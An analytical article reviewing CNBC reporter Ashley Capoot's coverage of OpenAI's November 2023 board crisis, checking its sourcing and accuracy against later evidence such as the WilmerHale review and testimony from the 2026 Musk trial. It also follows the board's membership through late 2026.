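# Ashley Capoot's CNBC coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

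## The five days at OpenAI and CNBC's reports on them

Ashley Capoot is a technology reporter at CNBC, a business news network. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back. Capoot has a confirmed byline on one article about the crisis, *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board*, written with CNBC colleague Rohan Goswami after the agreement. It describes the directors who joined and those who left. Other CNBC reporters covered the preceding days, and no other article by Capoot on the crisis has been found.

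Capoot was fairly new to the job. CNBC had hired Capoot as a full-time reporter on its technology and weekend news team in September 2022 (Ahmed, 2022, *Capoot joins CNBC as a full-time reporter*). OpenAI and its rival Anthropic became part of Capoot's beat only in May 2025 (Roush, 2025, *CNBC reporter Capoot adding AI coverage*). Seven months later, CNBC promoted Capoot from associate reporter (Roush, 2025, *CNBC promotes Capoot to tech reporter*).

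### A board that investors could not outvote

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk among its first backers. It later took commercial investment through a "capped-profit" company, whose investors could earn returns only up to a set limit, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. In 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation.

OpenAI's stated mission is to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can match humans in unfamiliar situations, and to ensure that it benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI's structure allowed the directors, for example, to fire the chief executive if they felt that the company was commercialising potentially dangerous AI at an unsafe speed.

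Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the investment firms Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital had also invested. None of the four had a seat on the board. At an ordinary startup, founders and investors hold the shares and can usually replace a board whose decision they dislike. OpenAI's investors had a claim on profits but no vote at the level where the decision was made.

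OpenAI's directors could act quickly because the bylaws let a majority of them remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving six: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The last four, the old board, formed a majority and removed Altman on Friday 17 November.

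### Friday and Saturday

CNBC's first report, *OpenAI's Sam Altman exits as CEO because 'board no longer has confidence'* (2023), was by Jonathan Vanian, with a contribution from Lora Kolodny. It relied almost entirely on OpenAI's announcement. Mira Murati, the technology chief, would replace Altman, while Brockman would lose the chair but remain president, reporting to the new chief executive. The board said it removed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, an accusation this report calls the candour charge. CNBC added that Microsoft's shares had closed down 1.7 percent, at $369.84, and that Altman had not immediately responded to a request for more information.

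The first sentence of that report uses the mild phrase "step down" for Altman's departure. OpenAI had called the change a "leadership transition". By the next day, CNBC was using the words "ousted" and "firing", and Brockman had quit.

The next day, CNBC published *OpenAI investors push to bring Altman back as CEO* (2023). NBC News, CNBC's sister network, ran the story and credited it to Rohan Goswami and Jordan Novet, so Capoot's later co-author was already covering the crisis by the weekend. An unnamed source told them that Microsoft, Tiger Global and Thrive were among the backers trying to get Altman reinstated. A person with knowledge of Sequoia's position said the firm would support Altman and Brockman in whatever they did next, including a new startup, and had told Microsoft that it would back an effort to bring them back.

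The Verge, a technology news site, had reported the talks first. Goswami and Novet credited it and repeated its report that Altman felt "ambivalent" about returning and would demand changes in governance. CNBC's coverage of the week contains many such second-hand reports, which it took from other outlets and had not confirmed itself. It usually flagged them with the word "reportedly" or the other outlet's name.

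Microsoft declined to comment, and Altman and Thrive did not immediately reply. The story includes no comment from the old board and no mention of a request for one. Readers on Saturday therefore had the directors' statement from Friday and the investors' side from anonymous sources.

CNBC first reported that Sequoia was as ready to follow Altman out of OpenAI as to support his return, but its later stories mentioned only the return. The next one described Sequoia as one of four investors working "to reverse the move", and Goswami and Capoot, citing CNBC's earlier reporting, later listed it among the firms that had been pushing for reinstatement. These descriptions aren't wrong, given what Sequoia had told Microsoft.

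Direct talks between Altman's side and the directors also began on Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023). Late that night, Altman posted on X that he loved the OpenAI team. Many employees replied with a heart, including Murati, whom the board had just chosen to replace him.

### Sunday: how CNBC reported Shear's appointment

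On Sunday evening, Bloomberg reported that Murati meant to rehire Altman and Brockman. Minutes later, The Information, a subscription technology site, reported that Sutskever had told staff that Altman would not return as chief executive and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, would take the role on an interim basis (Fortune, 2023).

CNBC's report on the appointment, *OpenAI is hiring former Twitch CEO Emmett Shear to run company*, is the best example of how its reporters worked that week, because they gave the source of nearly everything in it. The byline names Jordan Novet and Sophie Kiderlin, and a copy on the website of NBC's Boston station ends by crediting Ari Levy and Kiderlin as contributors. Neither the byline nor the contributor credit includes Capoot.

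Novet and Kiderlin acknowledged that The Information and Bloomberg had both reported the hiring earlier. One person familiar with the matter confirmed it to CNBC, asking for anonymity because the discussions were confidential. An OpenAI spokesperson did not immediately respond.

A single anonymous source is weak evidence on its own. The person could have been mistaken, and readers could not tell whether the same person had already spoken to the other two outlets, in which case all three reports would have relied on one source. Shear resolved the doubt overnight by announcing that he had accepted the job, and Novet and Kiderlin quoted him at length.

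Most of the story comes from public statements like that one. Shear called the role a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" and said that the board had handled Altman's removal "very badly", which had damaged trust in the company. He had spent the day with the directors, employees and several key partners. In his first 30 days, he planned to have the process that led to the crisis investigated and a report produced, and to change OpenAI's governance if needed. He also said he had learned that the board did not remove Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

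Shear was the best possible source on his own appointment and plans. But his account of the board's motives repeated what he had gathered while deciding whether to take the job, and CNBC had no account from a director, named or unnamed, to compare with his.

The Microsoft part of the story held up less well, because two days later Altman had a deal to return to OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had posted on X that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team. Altman reshared the post and added "the mission continues", a comment that Novet and Kiderlin found "somewhat cryptic". Yet near the top of the story they stated without qualification that Altman would now be joining Microsoft. They were relying on a public statement by a named chief executive, which is normally as strong a source as a reporter can have.

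### Monday: Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that Nadella's post went up just before midnight on Sunday. CNBC dated it to Sunday in one story and Monday in another, probably because of the late hour and the three-hour time difference between California and New York.

The offer also split the investors, whom CNBC had presented as one group. It gave Microsoft a way to keep Altman and perhaps much of OpenAI's staff whatever the directors decided. The venture capital firms had no such fallback, and their stakes in OpenAI might become worthless if the staff moved to Microsoft. Mathews reported that they were still fighting for Altman's reinstatement on Monday afternoon and considering all their options, including legal action.

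It was also not settled that Altman would go. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that he and Brockman were still willing to return to OpenAI if the directors who had removed him resigned.

In a letter of 20 November, employees gave the board an ultimatum, the wording of which was reproduced by Mezha.Media (2023), a Ukrainian technology site. They demanded that all current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate both Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, was one of the three directors who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

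The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. A sentence later they were firmer, writing that they would take this step "imminently" unless the board met their terms. They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for every OpenAI employee. Microsoft had not commented on any plan to hire the entire staff when Fortune covered the letter, so on that Monday the assurance rested on the signers' word.

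Brian Fung of CNN reported in *505 OpenAI employees threaten to quit* that the employees also accused the board of mishandling the firing, of giving too little evidence for its charge that Altman had not been candid, and of "negotiating in bad faith" with the company's executives.

The number of signatures rose through the day, and reports differ mainly because reporters counted at different times. Fung's headline figure was 505, about two-thirds of the staff. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* gave more than 700 of roughly 770. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

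Sutskever's signature mattered more than any other. On Sunday night he had told the staff that Altman was not coming back, but on Monday he signed a letter calling for the whole board, himself included, to resign. The other three directors still had the legal power to refuse, and for another day they did. But they would control very little if almost all the employees left, so the investors' lack of votes mattered less than it had on Friday. The employees had no votes either, but they could leave, and Microsoft's offer made that easier.

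No separate CNBC article on the letter or on Microsoft's offer has been found. CNBC covered the offer in its story on Shear and, two days later, described the letter as the work of "hundreds of employees". Goswami and Capoot accurately described the signers as the "vast majority" of the staff, but their sentence seems to place the demand "over the weekend", when the letter dates from Monday. In an interview with CNBC that Monday, Nadella said that governance at OpenAI needed to change, and Goswami and Capoot used the interview in their report.

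### Tuesday night: the agreement

On Tuesday 21 November, the dispute still looked like a stalemate. An internal memo referred to "intense discussions" to unify the company, and The Irish Times reported that employees and investors had failed to persuade the directors to resign.

Late that evening OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a different board, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The post appeared at 10 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco, which was 1 a.m. on Wednesday in New York, so accounts of the crisis give either date. Taylor would chair an initial board of three, and D'Angelo would be its only member from the old board.

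CNBC's story on Altman's return is available as a Newsio repost, *OpenAI brings Sam Altman back as CEO*, which has no byline. The story's authorship is unconfirmed, and nothing in the text suggests that Capoot wrote it.

On Saturday CNBC had relied on anonymous sources, but its story on Altman's return quotes none. Altman, Brockman, Nadella and Shear had all posted on X, and Thrive had issued a statement. Shear, who had led OpenAI for about two days, called the outcome "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". The story has no new comment from the four directors who had fired Altman.

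The deal was still only an agreement in principle. "We are collaborating to figure out the details," OpenAI wrote in the same post. OpenAI made Altman's return and the initial board official in a later post on its website, where Taylor thanked the employees in particular for helping to "find a path forward".

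## The Goswami and Capoot report on OpenAI's new board

After OpenAI announced the agreement, Goswami and Capoot wrote CNBC's guide to who would now control the company. Their report starts with Altman's return and Microsoft's reaction, profiles three members of the new board and three departing directors, and ends with a few paragraphs on what might come next.

The Nightly, an Australian news site, republished the report without a publication date. Goswami and Capoot place Nadella's reaction on "Wednesday", which was 22 November, and the firing on "Friday", so they were writing within a week of the firing. They also say that Bloomberg reported on Microsoft's wishes "Thursday", which would mean 23 November at the earliest. However, the Bloomberg story that fits their description, *Microsoft Discussing Governance Changes It Wants From OpenAI* (2023), came out on Tuesday. Bloomberg Law's copy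 is time-stamped just before midnight UTC on 21 November, or about 7 p.m. in New York. "Thursday" is probably a slip for "Tuesday", in which case the most likely date is Wednesday 22 November. Bloomberg may have run another story on Thursday, so the 23rd remains possible.

### The return and Microsoft's reaction

Goswami and Capoot open by saying that Altman "has returned" and that three new board members have replaced the leadership that ousted him. The first statement was slightly early. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) reports that OpenAI made his return official only on Wednesday 29 November.

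The second statement is wrong about D'Angelo. He had been a director since 2018 and was one of the four who removed Altman. Goswami and Capoot knew this, because further down they call him the only member of the previous board to keep a seat. Anyone who read only the opening would have thought that all the directors who fired Altman were gone, when one of them held one of the new board's three seats. Techzine's *Microsoft has demands for OpenAI* contains the same error, counting D'Angelo among three new members.

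Goswami and Capoot next give one sentence to Nadella's Monday interview with CNBC about OpenAI's governance. They then quote his post on X, where he said he was "encouraged" by the changes to the board and called them a "first essential step" towards better governance.

Nadella explained his complaint more clearly in a Bloomberg interview that Monday. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying "Surprises are bad." Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and wanted to hear about big changes before they happened. Asked whether he would seek a board seat, Nadella replied only that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes". He also said he did not know what Altman had done to get fired, beyond the "breakdown in communications" that the board had mentioned, so he was a better source on what Microsoft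 wanted than on whether the directors had been right.

Goswami and Capoot do tell readers that Microsoft was an investor and had pushed for Altman's return.

Goswami and Capoot don't mention that Altman had to face an internal investigation into his conduct, which Meyer (2023) reported on the Wednesday morning in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Their guide to the new board should have included it, because overseeing the investigation was one of the board's first jobs. Altman and Taylor listed it in their messages to staff a week later, along with enlarging the board and improving OpenAI's governance. Taylor and Summers formed the committee in charge of the investigation. D'Angelo, who would have been examining his own decision, was not on it.

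### The three who were in

Taylor, the new chair, had co-founded the software firm Quip, which Salesforce bought in 2016. He became Salesforce's co-chief executive in 2021 and left in January 2023. He had also chaired Twitter's board until Elon Musk bought the company, and was a director of the e-commerce platform Shopify. Goswami and Capoot add that he had started an AI company in February with a former Google executive, and that it was unclear whether he would stay involved.

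That was a fair question about the chair of another AI company. They could have asked the same about D'Angelo, whose company, Quora, was developing an AI chat platform called Poe. They mention Poe but not the possible conflict of interest.

Larry Summers, an economist, had been Treasury secretary under President Clinton, president of Harvard University and head of President Obama's National Economic Council. He was also a director of two technology companies, Block and Skillsoft. Goswami and Capoot suggest that his Washington connections could help OpenAI with lawmakers. They also quote him telling Bloomberg the previous December that ChatGPT could be "the most important general-purpose technology since the wheel or fire".

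Goswami and Capoot also mention in the profile that Summers left the Harvard presidency in 2006 after a backlash over remarks about women in science, for which he had apologised. They do not point out that the initial board had no women, although the previous board had two, Toner and McCauley. Six days later, Fortune (2023) published criticism that OpenAI had sent a "damning message" by not putting diversity first.

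D'Angelo had been Facebook's technology chief from 2006 to 2008. He had said nothing in public since the firing, but he had reshared someone else's post on X suggesting that his motives were not "crazy" or "vindictive". This is the closest thing in the report to a director defending the decision.

### The three who were out, and two more

Toner was a researcher and director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Goswami and Capoot describe her as one of the directors involved in pushing Altman out, and they mention a paper of hers that could be read as public criticism of OpenAI.

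McCauley's profile is the least detailed. It covers her work at the research institute Rand, her time as chief executive of the city-modelling firm GeoSim Systems and her marriage to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, but not her views about AI or her part in the firing.

The profile of Sutskever is the fullest, partly because he had a long public record. Goswami and Capoot count more than 130 research papers on his Google Scholar profile and note that he officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019. They report that he changed sides and write that he lost his seat "despite his about-face". But he had signed the staff letter, whose demands included his own departure from the board.

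Goswami and Capoot add that Sutskever's position as an executive did not appear to have changed. But it was still unsettled a week later, when Altman told the staff that he and Sutskever were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI".

The list of departures also omits Altman and Brockman. They had been two of the six directors, and neither returned to the board, as Tech.co pointed out in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*. Altman had been a director since OpenAI's founding in 2015. Goswami and Capoot may have left them out because they lost their seats on the first day, not through the agreement, but the omission makes the outcome look more one-sided than it was. Altman got his job back, but he had no vote on the board he now answered to, which still included one of the people who had fired him.

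### Where the information came from

Most of the biographical detail comes from public profiles and old interviews, and a reader could check it easily. Almost everything about private events is second-hand. Goswami and Capoot mark four statements with "reportedly" and name no outlet for any of them:

- OpenAI was negotiating over board representation for Microsoft or other big investors.
- D'Angelo had played a major role in the talks that brought Altman back.
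- Altman had objected to Toner's paper.
- A personal plea from Brockman's wife had helped to win Sutskever over.

Goswami and Capoot name the outlet in two other cases. They cite Semafor's report that Altman had been pushing for months to add directors, and Bloomberg's report that Microsoft wanted a larger and more experienced board.

The Bloomberg story, by Dina Bass, was more tentative than Goswami and Capoot's summary of it. TechCentral, a South African technology site, republished the text. Microsoft was still discussing its list of requests, which "may include" a bigger board and more experienced members, according to people who asked not to be named. Bass was writing hours before OpenAI announced the deal, so Microsoft's requests were a response to the board that had fired Altman and don't show what it thought of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as a group.

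Bass reported that Microsoft's contract already required OpenAI's board to get its approval for a merger, and that Microsoft wanted a veto, or at least advance notice, in more situations. Microsoft was also considering a board seat for one of its executives, but had to weigh this against possible trouble with US regulators. These details would have helped CNBC's readers, but Goswami and Capoot wrote only that it was unclear what "other protections or role" Microsoft might get.

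CNBC's own reporting in the piece consists of the Nadella interview, earlier reporting on the investors and the requests for comment. Taylor and D'Angelo did not immediately respond, and McCauley did not respond. Toner had not answered CNBC's previous attempts to reach her. A representative for Summers declined to comment. Goswami and Capoot do not say whether they approached Sutskever.

As a result, the head of Microsoft is the only person they quote on OpenAI's governance, and no director explains the firing. The reporters could not force anyone to talk, and they do say that the directors "never elaborated further" on their charge against Altman. But a reader would have learned much more about what OpenAI's largest investor wanted than about what had worried the board.

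### A more conventional company?

Goswami and Capoot base their main argument on the directors' experience. The previous board "included academics and researchers", they write, while the new directors came from business and technology. They conclude that OpenAI "may be transforming into a more conventional Silicon Valley startup on paper", and not just in spirit. They note, however, that OpenAI was still a capped-profit company under a nonprofit, which would continue to receive the excess profits.

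The two boards differed less than it seems. Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and McCauley had all run or helped to run technology companies, so business people already held a majority on the old six-member board. Summers had spent most of his career in universities and government. He sat on company boards but was hardly one of the "experienced technology and business executives" Goswami and Capoot describe.

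The board lost expertise in AI research and AI policy when Sutskever and Toner left. Greg Lau, who advises boards at the recruitment firm RSR Partners, told Fortune that Summers and Taylor would "bring a sense of order" but that OpenAI needed directors who understood the debate about where AI was going. Patricia Lenkov of Agility Executive Search also wanted the board to have legal and cybersecurity knowledge and more governance experience.

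Goswami and Capoot correctly predicted that the board would grow, but investors did not get the seats that the reported negotiations might have led to. In late November, a source told Reuters that the board did not plan to give seats to Microsoft or to investors such as Khosla Ventures and Thrive, according to PYMNTS's *Reports*. Microsoft instead got a non-voting observer, who could follow the board's discussions. That addressed Nadella's complaint about surprises, and perhaps it was enough to satisfy him. By January 2024, he had no issue with OpenAI's governance structure, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO says he's comfortable with OpenAI's non-profit board*, although OpenAI had not yet added any directors.

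OpenAI (2024) named the first new directors in March 2024: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time, after a law firm had reviewed his firing. According to Fortune (2024), Taylor said the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

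All three newcomers were women, and Seligman brought the legal experience that Lenkov had found missing. None of them was an AI researcher. Altman had been off the board for less than four months.

### The nonprofit since 2025

The capped-profit company lasted until October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes what replaced it. The commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of others it affects. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

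This change ended the arrangement for excess profits, which Goswami and Capoot had said would continue. All of OpenAI Group's owners now hold the same type of stock, which rises in value with the company. When the change took effect, the foundation held 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

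Goswami and Capoot were right that OpenAI was becoming more conventional, and its ownership became more conventional than they suggested. They were also right that the nonprofit kept control. Yet nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who supervise the company also govern it.

The table follows the nonprofit's board through these changes.

| Date | Directors |
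|---|---|
| Before the firing, November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After the agreement, November 2023 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Summers |
| March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Summers |
| Mid-2026 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Seligman |
| Late 2026 | The same eight, with David Vélez, Robin Vince and Paul Christiano |

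D'Angelo is now the longest-serving director, as Inside Philanthropy noted in a 2026 profile, although the opening of the CNBC report had counted him as new. Of the three members of the initial board, only Summers has left.

The appointments of July 2026 fit the idea of a conventional company well. Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the bank BNY. They joined as OpenAI was considering a stock market listing, possibly in 2027, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Vélez was once a partner at Sequoia, one of the investors without a board seat in 2023, as 康 (2026) notes in *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理*. But he left before founding Nubank in 2013 and does not represent the firm.

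Christiano's appointment in September 2026 suggests the opposite. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on how to make AI systems act as people intend, a problem known as alignment. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at the company. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee.

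Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

The researchers whose 2023 departure from the board Goswami and Capoot reported therefore have successors, but in a narrower role. Kolter and Christiano vote only on the foundation's board and attend the company's board as observers, while Vélez and Vince vote on both.

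## The board's reasons in the report and in later evidence

Goswami and Capoot say little about why the board fired Altman. They report the board's charge about his candour, but mention safety only in the profile of Toner, in connection with her October 2023 paper.

They also cut the candour charge short. In the full announcement, which *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) reproduces, the board added that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The shortened version accuses Altman of being less than honest but omits the charge that this had hindered the directors in their job of supervising OpenAI on behalf of its mission.

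Goswami and Capoot were also not quite right that the directors never elaborated. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a statement the directors issued on Sunday 19 November, standing by their decision. They wrote that Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company "in the manner it was mandated to do". They gave no example, so the public still did not know what Altman was supposed to have hidden. But the directors had now twice tied his candour to their oversight of the company, and CNBC's guide to the new board included neither passage.

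### Toner's paper

Toner wrote the paper, *Decoding Intentions*, with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It examines how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. *Decoding Intentions* argues that a promise carries more weight when whoever makes it has to give something up to make it or would lose something by breaking it, and uses OpenAI as one example. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it also published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Toner and her co-authors thought the card could have been a good signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot, Claude.

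According to Goswami and Capoot, the paper suggested that ChatGPT's launch "undermined the company's efforts to develop AI safely". This is slightly overstated, because the paper mostly discussed how OpenAI's commitment looked from outside and did not assess whether its own safety work had got worse. The rest of the summary is sound, as Toner and her co-authors did write that ChatGPT had pushed other companies to "accelerate or circumvent internal safety and ethics review processes".

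The summary leaves out Anthropic. The paper, which an OpenAI director co-wrote, made that competitor look more careful than OpenAI, and the comparison may have been what annoyed Altman most.

### What was public by the Wednesday

By the time Goswami and Capoot were writing, two people who had spoken to the directors had denied that safety was the reason for the firing. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) reproduces a memo that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent staff on 18 November. Lightcap wrote that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", and blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board.

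Shear went further two days later. He denied "any specific disagreement on safety", wrote that the directors' reasoning was "completely different from that", and said he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". CNBC carried all of this on 20 November, so Goswami and Capoot could have taken it from their own network.

Lightcap's denial covered only OpenAI's safety practices, and Shear's covered only a specific disagreement. Neither addressed whether the directors believed Altman had misled them about safety, which would be a complaint about honesty. Both men were relaying what they had learned from the board, and Lightcap had good reason to calm employees and customers.

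The staff letter said the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signers meant this as an accusation, and to most employees the directors' statement must have sounded mad. It makes more sense coming from directors of a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity and not to the company's investors or staff. But it concerns what the directors were prepared to lose once the staff revolted, so it doesn't explain why they fired Altman.

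Other reporters did describe a safety dispute. Some of the weekend's coverage, citing people familiar with the matter, presented the firing as the end of a power struggle between Altman, who wanted to sell products quickly, and Sutskever, who worried about OpenAI's commitment to safety. On 22 November, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people called the letter a key development before the firing.

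The Verge soon reported, also citing an unnamed person, that the board had never received such a letter. Toner's later accounts of the board's reasons do not include one either. The Reuters story probably came too late for Goswami and Capoot to use, and leaving it out did not harm their report. Their report was weaker for leaving out Shear and Lightcap, because readers who had followed the weekend's coverage had no way of knowing that people inside OpenAI disputed the safety theory.

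### The law firm's review and Toner's reply

In December 2023, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported, citing several unnamed people familiar with the board's thinking, that the directors had worried for months about Altman's "strategic maneuvering" and what they saw as a lack of transparency with them. One incident involved his conduct while lobbying for a director's removal. The board worried that an apology for that incident would make the incident look like the only reason for the firing, when the directors thought the problems went deeper. They declined to explain publicly, citing the independent investigation.

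The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation for the new board. Its lawyers interviewed former directors and executives and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They concluded that the old board fired Altman because the two sides had fallen out and trust between them was gone. The directors had not acted out of worry about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances or what it had told investors and customers. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also faulted the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer.

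The lawyers' review is the best evidence that safety was not the cause, since they had access to documents and people that no journalist had. But OpenAI released only a summary of it, so outsiders cannot tell which examples of lost trust the lawyers looked at, or whether any of them concerned safety.

Toner gave examples in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't judge how well those processes worked. She said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Toner was not under oath or cross-examined, and she was talking about a decision that many people had ridiculed.

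Replying for OpenAI, Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not driven the decision, but that finding did not address her claim about inaccurate information.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises details that the journalist Keach Hagey later reported. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The startup fund held $175 million, and Altman said he did not benefit from owning it.

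If Hagey is right about the enhancements, the directors had a concrete reason to doubt what Altman told them about safety, almost a year before they fired him.

### Sutskever under oath

The next evidence came from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which he claimed they had abandoned the charitable purpose he had given money for. Lawyers questioned the people involved in the firing under oath, including Sutskever in October 2025.

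Before the firing, Sutskever wrote a report on Altman at the other directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered Sutskever's testimony at the trial in Oakland, California. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

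Sutskever had prepared much of the case against Altman, a larger role than the CNBC report suggested when Goswami and Capoot wrote that he had aligned himself "for a time" with the directors who removed Altman. By Field's account, a good deal of the material in Sutskever's 52-page memo came from Murati, including screenshots and records of text messages. The memo and Murati's testimony therefore overlap, and they should not count as two independent sources for the same complaints.

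### Murati, Toner and Altman at the trial

The court played Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. When the lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

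Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The article adds that The New Yorker had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati called the difference a "misalignment" between the two men. That word leaves room for a misunderstanding, although her "no" did not. When lawyers also asked whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "not always," Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

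Murati testified that her issue was not safety but "Sam creating chaos", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider. Her account therefore does not prove that the firing was about safety, although Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* presented it as concern about Altman's safety record. She said Altman told different people different things and had trouble making big, controversial decisions. She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

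Murati was a complicated witness. She had supplied complaints to Sutskever, accepted Altman's job and then been the first to sign the staff letter. By 2026 she was running a competing AI company. Her text messages from the weekend of the firing are useful because she wrote them before there was a lawsuit. In one, which Field quotes, she told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). This was her impression of their position, given to the man they had fired, but she had just been in a meeting where, she told him, the directors had gone through all their reasons.

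Toner's testimony, also a recorded deposition, came closest to stating the board's full case. She cited Altman's "pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor", his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes", and concerns raised by two of his senior managers, Slashdot reported. The managers were Murati and Sutskever. Safety was not a separate item on her list, but elsewhere in the deposition she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to live posts by Lopatto (2026) for The Verge.

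Two other witnesses spoke about oversight. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the firing, said that all the directors had raised concerns that ChatGPT was released without telling them. Zilis worked for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly neutral, but Toner had made much the same complaint in 2024. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified for Musk that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company. TechCrunch also described the use of GPT-4 in India as one of the red flags that led to the firing.

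Altman responded on 12 May that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also questioned whether the candour charge was sincere, testifying that "I do have doubts that was the full reason" and that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", the Daily Journal reported.

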